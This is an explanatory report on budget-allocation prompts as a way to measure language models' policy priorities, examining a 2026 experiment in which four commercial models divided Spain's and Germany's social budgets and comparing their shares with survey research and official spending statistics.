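# Measuring the policy priorities of language models with public-budget tasks

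## What a budget-allocation task is

A budget-allocation task is a prompt that asks a language model to divide all of a fixed sum of money among a list of spending categories. A language model is a program, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that has learned from very large amounts of text to write more of it. Researchers use the task to find out which public aims a model favours when it has to choose among them. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes such models as a possible aid in simulating policies, analysing legislation and drawing up alternative budgets. An official who takes budget advice from a model has reason to know which aims that advice favours.

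Suppose a model is asked to divide 100 units among schools, hospitals, pensions and housing, and it answers 30, 35, 25 and 10. This list of shares is its allocation vector. Because the total is fixed, the model could give housing 20 units only by taking ten from schools, hospitals or pensions. If a researcher sends the same prompt again, the answer may be 28, 35, 25 and 12. Each independent answer to the same prompt is a run.

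Runs differ because a language model's answer is partly random. The model produces its answer piece by piece, computing a probability for every possible continuation, and software then draws one of them at random. The temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely continuation. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At a temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if the model assigns a probability of 60% to 30 and 40% to 35 as the figure for schools, 30 comes up about 64% of the time at a temperature of 0.7, which Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán used in their experiment with the social budgets of Spain and Germany. At a temperature close to zero, 30 comes up almost always.

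The researcher can also put a system prompt before the question. This is a standing instruction that usually gives the model a role. In the Spain and Germany experiment, it was "You are a public policy expert". The resulting shares are therefore a model's version of expert advice, and might differ from what the same model would write in another role.

The researcher uses the shares to infer an implicit priority, which is an ordering of aims based on how the model divides money rather than on what it says when asked about its views. In the invented example, hospitals come first and housing last. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán look for areas that a model favours systematically, so they need several runs, because a single high figure for hospitals could be due to chance.

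### What a fixed total adds and what it leaves out

A more familiar way to study political priorities is to ask whether respondents agree with statements such as "the government should spend more on housing." But a respondent can agree with every such statement, and people often do. AP-NORC's *Few want spending reductions on federal benefit programs* (2025) found that a majority of American adults thought the federal government spent too little on Medicare (health insurance for older people), Social Security (the public pension) and education. Bartels, in *The Opinion-Policy Disconnect*, compared 23 countries and found that citizens in every country and every year wanted more spending on health, education, old-age pensions, the environment and law enforcement.

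Answers to separate questions about taxes, spending and the deficit can seem inconsistent. In *Americans on the FY 2020 Federal Budget*, Kull, Fehsenfeld and colleagues (2019) describe majorities who want a smaller deficit but would cut very few programmes and have little interest in higher taxes. They attribute this to pollsters asking each question in isolation. In *Measuring Attitudes towards Public Spending using a Multivariate Tax Summary Experiment*, Barnes, Blumenau and Lauderdale also attribute the apparent inconsistency to the questionnaire, arguing that people can consistently want both high spending and low taxes if no question makes them choose. They cite earlier work by Hansen, who found that people gave highly consistent answers about packages that paired a rise in one area with a cut in another.

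The same reasoning applies to a language model. If a model endorses more money for schools, hospitals, pensions and housing in four separate answers, a researcher learns nothing about how the model ranks them. Asking the model to divide 100 units among the four gives a ranking.

Because the total is fixed, a budget with K categories has only K − 1 free shares, and the last is whatever remains. The differences between the model's budget and any other budget of the same size must therefore sum to zero. Suppose the actual budget in the example gives schools 25 units, hospitals 25, pensions 40 and housing 10. The model's answer is then 15 units short on pensions, 5 over on schools and 10 over on hospitals. Someone who reports both that the model gives too little to pensions and that it gives too much to other categories is largely reporting the same fact twice.

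A fixed total prevents people from expressing some real opinions. On average, British respondents surveyed by Barnes and colleagues favoured paying more tax to fund large increases across the major spending categories, but someone who can only divide 100 units cannot express that preference. *A dynamic method of citizen preference revelation* distinguishes two approaches that survey researchers take to this problem. They can ask citizens to choose service levels within the government's actual budget, or ask what they would be willing to pay as their share of the spending they want. The paper proposes a survey that combines both.

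The shares also don't show how strongly a respondent feels. She may split money 55 to 45 between two services because the choice hardly matters to her, or because she thinks every unit taken from either one does serious harm. Differences in cost make the shares still harder to interpret. A country can run good courts for a small fraction of what it needs for decent pensions, so a respondent who gives courts a small share may still be funding them fully.

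A large share for a category also doesn't imply a wish to spend more on it. Someone who wants the most benefit from a fixed sum moves money between categories until the last unit does as much good in one as in any other. If u<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) is the benefit of spending x<sub>i</sub> on category i, the best division (as long as every category gets something) equalises the slopes u<sub>i</sub>′(x<sub>i</sub>), but the amounts x<sub>i</sub> may be very unequal. Pensions could get 40 units and housing 5, even though the next unit would do as much good in either. Real budget-makers also seem to treat gains and losses differently. *Spending and Cutting are Two Different Worlds* reports an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned Danish local councillors to a scenario where their municipality's grant either rose or fell. The areas that councillors cut least when the grant fell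 were rarely the ones that received extra money when it rose. A single division of a fixed sum, whether by a councillor or a model, is therefore a poor guide to where an additional euro would go.

### From poker chips to online budgets

Survey researchers were working on these difficulties decades before anyone asked a language model a budget question. In a constant-sum question, respondents divide a fixed number of points among several items, and in a budget-pie question, they divide a circle into slices. Researchers have used variants of both for quite different purposes.

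*A Model of Voting Behavior for Revealing Public Sector Demands* (Weisz, Denzau and Walcutt, 1977) uses a 1976 description to present an early variant, the Priority Evaluator Technique, which was designed to estimate how much people valued environmental quality. An interviewer showed the respondent several features of the environment, each available at various levels of quality with a price for each level. The respondent received token money and had to spend all of it, buying exactly one level of every feature. The interviewer then repeated the exercise with budgets of other sizes to show where respondents spent additional money, which a single allocation cannot show.

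To predict votes, Weisz and colleagues visited residents of a townhouse development in Tucson, Arizona, with a board that held 100 poker chips, each standing for one percent of the local budget. The chips were first divided among six services to match the existing budget, and each resident moved them to create the budget he or she most preferred. Only two of the 32 residents left the chips as they were. One of the others took twelve chips from health and welfare and gave ten to parks and recreation and two to fire protection. In the analysis, the researchers divided each share by the share of the sixth service and took logarithms, partly because the six shares have a fixed sum, so any five determine the sixth.

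According to the theory Weisz and colleagues were testing, a budget built from the players' median preferences should win a two-way vote against any other. They went back to residents with a ballot between the median budget and the existing one, without saying which was which, and 19 of 30 chose the median. This is a small result from a single housing development, and the researchers suspected that the starting position of the chips might have biased the game. Still, the ballot let them check the game's result against something outside it, which a researcher who gives the same game to a language model cannot do in this way.

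A more recent survey of people is the closest in form to the tasks given to models. In *Allocating government budgets according to citizen preferences*, Soguel, Caperchione and Cohen (2020) asked 428 people in Greece, Italy and Switzerland to divide 100 units among ten functions of government. They adapted the idea from contingent valuation, a method in which people state what they would pay for something that has no market price, such as a clean lake. They wanted only to learn whether people answer such a question at random or according to some pattern.

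The instructions were unusually explicit about what a unit meant. Respondents had to give each function a number of units that matched the importance they placed on the state's role in it. They were to imagine that they alone decided and were accountable to no one, and there were no right or wrong answers. Education, health and social protection received the largest shares, in that order, and the allocations varied with respondents' country and personal characteristics. Soguel and colleagues read this as evidence that people can tell the functions apart and state preferences among them. Their respondents were students on master's and advanced courses, civil servants, entrepreneurs and head teachers, so the finding may not extend to people less interested in public administration.

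Computers made it possible to show respondents the consequences of each change. The researchers D'Attoma, Tuxhorn and Steinmo define an interactive budget tool as an online simulation in which people adjust items and immediately see the effect on the whole budget, according to American City & County's *When budget surveys fall short*. Such tools differ in whether they fix the total. In a study by Bonica, which Barnes and colleagues discuss, American undergraduates reallocated the existing federal budget while taxes and the deficit stayed constant. In the questionnaire for the Program for Public Consultation's *Ohioans on the FY 2025 Federal Budget* (2025), respondents could change taxes as well as spending and see the effect on a projected deficit of $1.9 trillion. Researchers can therefore learn something from these answers about how large a government respondents prefer, which Bonica's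 design does not allow.

Barnes and colleagues doubt that most people can produce a full budget, and note that success with undergraduates is little evidence that they can. Their survey instead asks each respondent to choose between the current British budget and an alternative that changes three spending categories and sometimes the level of tax, while staying in balance. A statistical model then estimates the population's preferences from many such choices. This practical concern doesn't apply to language models, which will fill in a list of seventy items, but it is less clear whether each figure reflects a considered judgement.

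### Functions, projects and claimants

The recipients of the money strongly affect what a task can measure. In all the examples with 100 units, the recipients were government functions (broad purposes such as health or defence), and the answer was the share of the budget given to each.

Other tasks concern local projects. Many towns practise participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget. On a platform that Stanford Engineering describes, residents weigh up, for example, a new playground against bicycle lanes or a library. In *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, Damle and Faltings (2025) give language models this kind of problem. The model must select a set of projects whose total cost stays within the budget. It cannot fund part of a project, and it may leave some money unspent. The prompt also sets the goal, which is to maximise total benefit as measured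 by residents' votes. Damle and Faltings can therefore score each selection against one that an algorithm computes. The scores chiefly measure the model's skill at serving other people's preferences.

In a third group of tasks, the recipients are individual claimants, such as patients who need the same scarce treatment or households that apply for the same grant, and the question is what makes one person's claim stronger than another's. This report covers tasks that divide money among government functions. The prompt contains no votes to add up or people to compare, and the model has to use its own order of priority.

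### What counts as social spending

The budgets that Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán used cover only part of what a government spends. They adapted their twelve spending areas, which include education, justice and the environment, from a classification of social expenditure by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that publishes comparable statistics. The OECD classification has nine areas: old age, survivors, incapacity, health, family, programmes that help people into work, unemployment, housing, and a remainder that includes aid to the poor. It excludes defence, roads, police and schools, although it counts childcare and early education under family.

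Social spending is large and lopsided. Social protection, a closely related measure, averaged 27.3% of gross domestic product in the European Union in 2024. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán give approximate European ranges for how social spending divides:

| Area | Approximate share of social spending |
|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% |
| Health | 25–30% |
| Family and children | 8–10% |
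| Disability | 6–8% |
| Unemployment | 5–6% |
| Housing | 1–3% |

Pensions and health together add up to roughly 65 to 75 of every 100 euros. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán attribute this large share to decades of commitments under contributory pension schemes and to the ongoing costs of health care. Workers in a contributory scheme pay in throughout their careers and gain a legal right to a pension, which the state must pay every month for as long as they live. Hospitals must pay their staff even when political priorities change, and an ageing population increases both pension and health costs.

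European governments therefore cannot choose how to spend most of their social budgets in any given year. A finance minister would have to change the law and face opposition from pensioners to halve the pension share, whereas a model only has to write a smaller number. Barnes and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem in Britain and left debt interest and government administration out of the categories they varied, because a government has little discretion over either. The prompts for Spain and Germany kept pensions as one of twelve areas.

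## The experiment with Spain's and Germany's social budgets

In April 2026, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán asked four commercial language models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok-4. Each model answered six times for each country, for a total of 48 allocations. DeepSeek is Chinese and the other three companies are American. The researchers included a Chinese model to find out whether a model's country of origin affects how it divides the money.

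### How the task worked

The researchers sent their prompts through each company's application programming interface (API), which lets a program query a model without using the chat website. They gave every model the role of public policy expert and a temperature of 0.7. They limited each answer to 4,000 tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

The prompt for Spain gave a total of $390 billion, about 26% of gross domestic product, and listed the country's main problems as youth unemployment of about 28%, a housing crisis, rapid ageing, underfunded long-term care, regional inequality and the emptying of the countryside. The prompt for Germany gave a total of $1.20 trillion, about 28% of gross domestic product, and listed ageing, the integration of more than two million refugees, the cost of the energy transition, housing shortages in large cities and the economic divide between east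 and west. One percent of the budget was worth $3.9 billion in Spain and $12 billion in Germany.

The spending list came next. The researchers had split the twelve areas, or macro-areas, into 72 sub-categories, including eleven for health and five for pensions. For each sub-category, the model had to give a percentage, a dollar amount and a justification of one or two sentences. The percentages had to add up to exactly 100.

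Within each country, only the model changed, so the researchers reasonably attribute differences between the answers to the models. But the design can't show which feature of a model produces a given budget, because the four differ in their training text, their architecture and the way their developers adjusted their behaviour afterwards. Because one pattern appears in all four models, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán nevertheless conclude that it comes from the training text and not from any developer's later adjustments. However, all four companies make such adjustments, and these could push the models in the same direction. The researchers propose adding models such as Llama and Mistral, which would be a better test because some of them have had less adjustment of this kind.

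### What the models answered

The table shows the shares given in the paper's text, as percentages of the whole social budget. In cells with two entries, Spain comes first and Germany second, and a dash marks a missing figure. Where a cell has only one figure, the paper doesn't name the country. Blank cells have no published figure.

| Area | Sub-categories | GPT-4o | Claude | DeepSeek | Grok | Four-model average |
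|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 5 | 7.9 / 8.0 | 25.6 / 19.7 | 16.4 / 13.7 | – / 14.8 | 15.3 / 14.1 |
| Health | 11 | | 22.4 / 25.7 | | | 18.6 |
| Employment and labour market | 7 | | | | | 11.2 |
| Housing and homelessness | 7 | | | | | 8.7 / 8.2 |
| Children and family | 6 | | | | | 5.9 |
| Migration and integration | 5 | | | | 3.4 / 4.8 | 2.1 / 3.5 |
| Social inclusion and poverty | 4 | | | | – / 5.0 | |
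| Justice and legal assistance | 4 | | 1.1 / – | | 2.5 | |
| Education | 7 | | | | | |
| Gender equality and non-discrimination | 7 | | | | | |
| Community and civic life | 5 | | | | | |
| Environment and social sustainability | 4 | | | | | |

The single averages for health, employment and family are probably for Spain, because the researchers list them beside a housing average of 8.7%, which they elsewhere identify as Spain's.

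Pensions are the only area with figures for nearly every model, and the amounts vary widely. Claude gave pensions about a quarter of the Spanish budget, or $100 billion, while GPT-4o gave them $31 billion. Grok's Spanish share is missing, but the other three shares and the average imply that it was about 11.3%. The same calculation for Germany gives 15.0%, close to the published 14.8%, so the method seems sound.

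Claude concentrated its money more than any other model. It gave pensions and health together 48% of its Spanish budget and 45% of its German one, while the average justice item in Spain got only 0.3%. GPT-4o spread its money much more evenly, averaging between 0.4% and 1.7% per item in most Spanish areas. Grok also avoided very small shares. It gave more than any other model to ten of the twelve areas in Spain, all except pensions and health, and to eight of the twelve in Germany. DeepSeek gave the smallest share in most areas in both countries.

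All four models allocated much less to pensions and much more to housing than real governments do. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán treat this as their main result.

### Five predictions and their verdicts

One of the researchers' five hypotheses was that the three American models would give significantly more than DeepSeek to gender equality, LGBTI+ rights and protection against discrimination. They judge this partly confirmed for those categories and refuted for the budget as a whole. They report that DeepSeek gave less to gender equality, but the text contains no share for that area, and their significance tests cover only the other eleven areas. They based the refutation on a comparison of entire budgets, in which Claude and DeepSeek were the most similar pair. But two budgets can agree closely on pensions and health and still differ on an item worth one percent, so this comparison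 is little evidence for or against the original prediction. Because the experiment included only one Chinese model, it also can't distinguish a difference between countries from a difference between companies.

They also expected every model to give housing less than its real share, which they put at about 2%, but the averages were 8.7% and 8.2%. This is the clearest of the five results, although both prompts had named housing as a national problem.

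The researchers also hypothesized that the models would rank priorities similarly, with health and education at the top. They call this partially confirmed, writing that health and education were among every model's main priorities but that the models differed too much on pensions to count as converging. Even the confirmed part needs some qualification, because Claude gave its largest share in Spain to pensions. The text doesn't report the education shares, so their size is unclear.

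The researchers also predicted that allocations would respond to the problems described in each country's prompt, and they consider this weakly confirmed. Claude put pensions first in Spain and health first in Germany, and Grok gave somewhat more to migration in Germany. GPT-4o and DeepSeek barely adjusted their allocations.

The remaining hypothesis was that no model would give more than 2% to politically sensitive categories, such as the integration of ethnic minorities or support for migrants and unaccompanied minors. The researchers regard it as confirmed. They report that care for unaccompanied minors, programmes against human trafficking and the integration of ethnic minorities never "systematically" exceeded 1% in any of the 48 runs, but they don't explain what "systematically" means.

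This verdict depends on applying the limit to single items. The whole area of migration and integration averaged 2.1% in Spain and 3.5% in Germany, where Grok gave it 4.8%, so the prediction would fail if the limit applied to the area. Single items can easily stay under 2%, because the average item in a list of 72 gets only 1.4%. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán describe the low shares as under-representation and link them to biased training text, but to support that they would need figures for what Spain and Germany actually spend on these items, and they give none. The shares are low, but a model with no particular attitude to migrants could have produced them.

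### Were the answers complete?

All these shares rest on the assumption that each answer covered the whole list and added up to 100%, as the prompt required. The paper doesn't mention checking this or describe how the researchers handled any faulty answers. They could have discarded them, asked again, rescaled the figures or counted missing items as zero, and each choice would have affected the averages differently.

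The limit of 4,000 tokens may have been too low for some answers. Divided among 72 items, it leaves about 55 tokens each, or roughly 40 English words, for the item's name, percentage, dollar amount and justification. Any headings or introduction also counted toward the limit. One short sentence of justification per item would fit, but two could easily exceed the limit, and an answer that reaches it stops there, even mid-sentence.

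Items at the end of the list would then be the first to disappear. The last three areas in the paper's list are justice, the environment and migration. If the prompt used the same order and the researchers counted missing items as zero, cut-off answers would have lowered the average for migration in particular, which would further weaken the finding about migrants and minorities. But the paper doesn't include the full prompt, so the order is unknown.

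Length limits can matter even when the answer is complete. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had language models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, distribute welfare in a different kind of task, and found that limiting the length of the answer easily changed the allocations. A model that has to be brief might, for instance, group items together or use round numbers.

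Some of the published figures are also hard to explain if every answer covered every budget item. For Spain, GPT-4o gave each of the five pension items an average of 1.8%, which adds up to 9.0%, but its reported pension total is 7.9%. Rounding can't account for the gap. Claude's average of 5.1% per item adds up to 25.5%, which matches its reported 25.6% to within rounding. The GPT-4o figures would be consistent if its answers included an average of about 4.4 pension items per run and the per-item average excluded the missing ones. Alternatively, the paper may contain a simple error.

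The rankings are odd as well. In Spain, Grok gave more than GPT-4o to pensions and to the ten areas where Grok came first. If both budgets added up to 100%, GPT-4o must have made up the whole difference by giving more to health. GPT-4o's eleven health items total about 19%, so Grok's share for health would have to be about 15% or less.

DeepSeek's Spanish budget is harder to reconcile with a total of 100%. DeepSeek gave pensions 9.2 points less than Claude did and gave health no more than Claude did. It also had the smallest share of any model in most of the twelve areas. To reach 100%, it would have had to give a combined total of at least nine points more than Claude in at most four areas. This is possible, but it seems more likely that some of DeepSeek's answers added up to less than 100%.

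However, GPT-4o's answers are unlikely to be missing large parts. It used the word "billion" about 400 times in its justifications for each country, and six complete answers contain 432 items. If it used the word about once per item, its answers must have included most of the items, though a few per run could still be missing.

The published averages aren't enough to resolve this question. The six available for Spain add up to about 62%, if the single figures are Spanish. The remaining 38 points would have to come from education, gender equality, social inclusion, community life, justice and the environment, for which the text gives no averages. Anyone could check the totals in a few minutes with the 48 original answers, but the researchers don't appear to have released them.

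### Which models answered, and whether anyone can ask them again

None of the four models was its developer's newest in April 2026, when the experiment took place. GPT-4o dates from 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page shows that the company had already released Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 to succeed it. On 14 April, Anthropic told developers that it would soon withdraw Sonnet 4. Many people had used the four models, but the results may not hold for the models that replaced them.

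It isn't certain which DeepSeek model took part. The researchers call it DeepSeek-V3 and used the API name "deepseek-chat", but the company has repeatedly moved that name to newer models. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the name referred to V3 from December 2024, to V3.2 from December 2025 and to V4-Flash from 24 April 2026. The paper dates the experiment only to April 2026, so the original V3 can't have produced the answers. They came from V3.2 or, if the researchers ran the experiment in the last week of the month, from V4-Flash.

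The description of the prompt is also incomplete. The methods section lists five German problems, and a shortage of skilled workers isn't one of them. But when Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán discuss the results, they say the German prompt described that shortage. A researcher who rebuilt the prompt from the published description would probably get a slightly different one.

No later version of the paper or independent replication seems to have appeared, and an exact repeat is now difficult. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 June 2026, and requests to it on the company's own platforms now fail. The recommended replacement, Sonnet 5.5, accepts only the default temperature, so it can't be run at the experiment's setting of 0.7. According to xAI's *Migration Guides*, the company retired grok-4-0709, a dated version of Grok-4, on 15 May 2026 and redirects requests for it to Grok 4.3.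 A program that requests the old version will therefore still run without an error, but its answers will come from Grok 4.3.

DeepSeek planned to discontinue the name "deepseek-chat" in July 2026. V3 is an open-weight model, so researchers can still download its trained parameters and run it themselves if they have enough computing power, but it is not the version that answered in April. GPT-4o may also become unavailable soon. A user wrote on OpenAI's developer forum in October 2026 that it would shut down on 14 January 2027.

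## Real budgets as a standard of comparison

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán judge the models' answers against a reference budget, which they built from statistics published by the OECD and Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. It lists an approximate European range for each category's real share of social spending, from 40–45% for pensions down to 1–3% for housing. The researchers apply the same list to Spain and Germany, and they interpret large departures from it as signs of bias in how a model distributes money.

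By this standard, the models gave pensions far too little. Their average for Spain was 15.3%, while the midpoint of the pension range is 42.5%, about 2.8 times as much. The models gave housing 4.4 times its reference share and employment twice its share. They gave health 8.9 percentage points less than its reference share and family 3.1 points less. Claude came closest on pensions, but even its figure for Spain was about 17 points below the midpoint.

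The researchers think this happens because language models reflect public debate more than public accounts, and the housing crisis and youth unemployment get far more attention than contributory pensions. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how often each subject comes up in public debate or in training text. Pensions also get plenty of attention. Euronews (2025), for instance, calls France's suspended pension reform controversial. The two budgets may also cover different things, and that possibility should be ruled out first.

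### What each budget covers

The reference budget covers social spending, which *The OECD SOCX Manual* (Adema and Fron, 2019) defines as support for households and individuals in circumstances that harm their welfare. To count, a programme must have a social purpose and either redistribute money between people or make participation compulsory. The OECD total excludes schools, and none of the nine policy areas covers the environment or the courts, although legal aid can fall into the remainder.

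The models' list was much wider, with 27 of its 72 items covering education, gender equality, community life, justice and the environment. But the budget was not correspondingly larger. The totals in the prompts, 26% of gross domestic product for Spain and 28% for Germany, match the researchers' figures for the two countries' social spending. Official statistics suggest that the German total was, if anything, low. Eustat's *Social Welfare expenditure indicators by country. 2023*, a table from the Basque statistical office, puts German spending on social protection at €1,262 billion, or 29.9% of gross domestic product, compared with $1.20 trillion in the prompt.

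The models therefore had to fund schools and courts from a sum that real governments spend on pensions, hospitals and benefits. A model that reproduced every real spending figure would have run out of money before the end of the list. Any money a model allocated to schools would make the areas with reference figures look underfunded.

Conversely, the reference budget allocates 6–8% to disability, which isn't one of the twelve macro-areas. The models may have funded it through items under health, employment or social inclusion, but this isn't clear from the paper's text. The reference budget also has no figure for survivors' benefits, which go mainly to widows, widowers and orphans. The midpoints of its ranges add up to only 93.5%.

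Only five areas appear in both budgets: pensions, health, family, housing and employment (if it is comparable with unemployment). But the paper's methods section describes an average deviation from the reference over "twelve comparable macro-areas". To calculate that average, the researchers would have needed reference figures for the other areas, such as education and justice, and they don't give any.

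### The gaps after rescaling

A fairer comparison keeps only the five common areas and rescales each budget so that their shares add up to 100%. If an area has a share m<sub>i</sub> and the five shares add up to M, its rescaled share is m<sub>i</sub>/M. The models' averages for these areas add up to 59.7%, and the reference midpoints add up to 86.5%. The rescaled figures below are calculated from the published numbers and are not findings of the paper.

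| Area | Models (%) | Reference midpoint (%) | Models, rescaled (%) | Reference, rescaled (%) | Models relative to reference, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | 15.3 | 42.5 | 25.6 | 49.1 | 2.8 times lower, then 1.9 |
| Health | 18.6 | 27.5 | 31.2 | 31.8 | 1.5 times lower, then about equal |
| Family | 5.9 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 10.4 | 1.5 times lower, then about equal |
| Employment | 11.2 | 5.5 | 18.8 | 6.4 | 2.0 times higher, then 3.0 |
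| Housing | 8.7 | 2.0 | 14.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 times higher, then 6.3 |

The gaps for health and family almost disappear. The researchers report that the models underfund health by about a third, but this seems to result mostly from the longer list. The pension gap remains but is much smaller, and the housing gap grows.

Rescaling produces this pattern because it multiplies the ratio of the models' share to the reference share by the same number in every area, 86.5/59.7, or about 1.45. This brings areas where the models gave too little closer to the reference and pushes the others further away. No single multiplier could remove both the pension gap and the housing gap.

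The calculation also assumes that a model with no schools or courts on its list would spread the freed money in proportion to what it gave the other areas. About 40 points would become available, and a model would have to put 34 of them into pensions to match the rescaled reference. That seems unlikely, but nobody appears to have checked. A researcher could test this by sending the same prompt but listing only the areas in the reference budget.

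Comparing two areas directly avoids rescaling. For every euro the models gave housing in Spain, they gave pensions €1.76, whereas the reference midpoints imply about €21. This difference is the same whether or not either budget includes schools, and it is probably the most reliable way to state the study's main result.

The inputs are rough because the reference figures are midpoints of rounded ranges, and the single averages given for health, family and employment may cover Spain alone or both countries. Using the ends of the ranges instead puts the rescaled pension gap between about 1.8 and 2.1, so that finding is fairly stable. The housing gap could be between 3.9 and 13.4, because the reference share for housing ranges from 1% to 3%.

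### What Spain and Germany actually spend

A single European list also hides large differences between the two countries. Eustat's *Expenditure on social benefits by functions and country (% horizontal). 2023* (2025) republishes Eurostat's figures on benefits by purpose.

| Purpose | Study's reference (%) | EU (%) | Spain (%) | Germany (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old age | 40–45 | 41.4 | 41.6 | 36.1 |
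| Survivors | none | 5.6 | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| Sickness and health care | 25–30 | 29.6 | 28.6 | 33.3 |
| Family and children | 8–10 | 8.7 | 5.7 | 12.1 |
| Disability | 6–8 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| Unemployment | 5–6 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| Housing | 1–3 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Social exclusion | none | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

The reference matches European spending reasonably well, except on unemployment, and is still current. WAM's *EU social benefits expenditure up 5% to €5 183 billion in 2025* (2026) gives estimates for 2025 of 41.5% of benefits for old age and 30.0% for sickness and health care. But the reference doesn't fit Spain, which spends less than it on family and housing, or Germany, which spends more on family and health and less on unemployment. Euronews reports that Germany spends a larger share of its gross domestic product on health than any other EU country, and that Spain ranks third on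 unemployment support.

Using Spain's actual budget as the standard changes some of the results. The models gave family 5.9% on average, which the researchers count as a shortfall against 9%, but Spain spends almost exactly 5.9%, even before rescaling. Combining old age and survivors as pensions and rescaling the Spanish figures gives pensions 55.3%, health 31.2%, family 6.2%, unemployment 6.8% and housing 0.5%. Compared with these figures, the models' health share is the same to one decimal place, their family share is 0.3 percentage points lower, and the pension gap rises to 2.2 points.

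The housing gap becomes very large, at 14.6% for the models against 0.5% for Spain, but part of it comes from definitions. European statistics limit housing benefits to means-tested help with rent or owners' costs, including cheap rents in social housing. They leave out grants for building homes and count shelters for homeless people under social exclusion. The models' area, "housing and homelessness", had seven items. If some of those items paid for construction or shelters, Spain spends more than 0.5% on the same things.

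The employment comparison has a similar problem. The study compares the money models allocate to "employment and labour market" with a reference share for unemployment. The OECD treats unemployment benefits as one area and job training, employment services and hiring incentives as another. A reference that covered both would be larger, so the gap would be smaller.

The statistics also give no support to the claim that the models neglect migrants, at least compared with governments. In the European classification, support for refugees and migrants belongs mainly to social exclusion, alongside help for destitute people and people with addictions. Together, these took 2.0% of benefits in Spain and 0.7% in Germany, while the models gave 2.1% and 3.5% to migration and integration alone. The comparison is loose, since a refugee's medical treatment counts as health spending and language courses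 may not count at all.

Claude's answers may reflect a real difference between the countries, although Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán write that no model reproduced the quantitative differences between the two welfare systems. For every €100 that Claude gave health, it gave pensions €114 in Spain and €77 in Germany, a drop of about 33%. The official figures, including survivors' benefits, are €177 and €125, a drop of about 30%. Claude gave pensions too little relative to health in both countries, but its figures differed between them by roughly the right proportion. With only two countries and one pair of spending areas, this could be a coincidence.

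The "real budget" also depends on what one counts. The researchers write that pensions make up more than two thirds of Spain's social benefit spending, but also that they cost 12.6% of gross domestic product out of a social budget of 26%, which is about 48%. Both can be right if the first figure leaves out health care, because old age and survivors' benefits make up 51% of all Spanish benefits and 71% of those other than health. Totals vary too. Eurostat's *Government expenditure on social protection* gives 19.2% of gross domestic product for the EU in 2023, whereas the broader measure in the Basque table comes to 27.8%. The broader measure includes some private schemes and health care, which government accounts list separately.

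### Whether a model should match a real budget

Even a perfectly matched reference budget would show only what countries spend, so a model whose budget shares differ from it isn't necessarily wrong.

Much of the money pays for promises that governments made long ago. Adema and Fron point out that a substantial part of pension payments, the part financed by employers' contributions, can be regarded as deferred wages, or pay that pensioners earned decades ago. The OECD excludes wages from social spending and includes pensions only by convention, because almost all of them would otherwise drop out of the database. On this view, the size of the pension bill is a poor measure of how important today's voters or ministers consider old age compared with housing.

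European social protection statistics include some money that never passes through a public budget, such as the wages that employers must keep paying to workers who are off sick. A government can change the law on sick pay, but it cannot divide this money among schools and hospitals.

A real budget also records how all the money is divided, while advice is usually about how to spend the next euro. If Spain spends €100 on pensions for each euro of housing support, as the table roughly implies, a minister could accept every existing pension commitment and still think that the next billion would do more good in housing. Agreeing with the minister would not make an adviser biased against pensioners. But the prompt asked for the whole budget, so a model's answer could reflect a priority for the next billion only by changing the total shares.

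The prompt listed each country's unmet needs, which may have encouraged responses that put money where those problems were. The high shares for housing and employment would then mean only that these areas need more attention. The experiment can't distinguish this from a belief that housing should take 9% of all social spending.

The models' budgets would be disastrous if taken literally, though. By the study's figures, Spain spends about $189 billion a year on pensions on the prompt's scale, while the four models allocate an average of $60 billion. Even Claude's $100 billion is only a little over half of current spending. No government could make such a cut in one year, and an expert adviser should know that.

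Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán want to know whether officials can safely use language models to support budget decisions. The best argument for comparing the models' figures with a real budget is that an official who took those figures at face value would start from a plan that ignores most existing commitments. When judging safety, it hardly matters whether the cause is a preference, a gap in the model's information or a misreading of the task. A real budget also arguably has some democratic authority, because elected governments have amended it for decades and have had many chances to abandon the pension system.

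Real budgets can't serve as a target, because a model that returned the current budget exactly would score perfectly and give no advice. The researchers suggest several corrections, including training models on real budgets, putting OECD figures in the prompt and adjusting the answers afterwards to fit the OECD distribution. The last of these would remove the gap by construction, and the adjusted answer would mostly repeat information the official already had.

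Putting the current budget in the prompt is more promising if the question changes too. A researcher could state what Spain spends now and which payments the law protects, then ask the model to move 1% of the total. Any shift toward housing would be a proposal for a marginal change, and the model's not knowing the accounts couldn't explain it. The starting figures might still keep the answer close to them, as the researchers in Tucson suspected of their poker chips, so it would help to repeat the task with several different starting budgets.

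### What citizens choose

A second standard is what citizens choose when they face the same trade-off. Researchers can use it to study whose priorities a model's answer resembles, which they can't do with government accounts.

The survey by Soguel and colleagues in Greece, Italy and Switzerland suggests that people depart from real budgets too. Respondents gave social protection the third-largest share, which can't be more than a third of the total. Eurostat reports that social protection, which includes pensions, took 39.3% of government spending in the EU in 2023. So the respondents also gave social protection less than governments do, and perhaps much less.

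The match is imperfect, since Switzerland is outside the EU and the respondents divided units by the importance of the state's role. But people who divide a budget by importance don't reproduce the accounts, and there is no obvious reason to expect a language model to do so. A gap between a model's budget and a real one therefore isn't evidence of anything peculiar to language models until someone has given people the same task.

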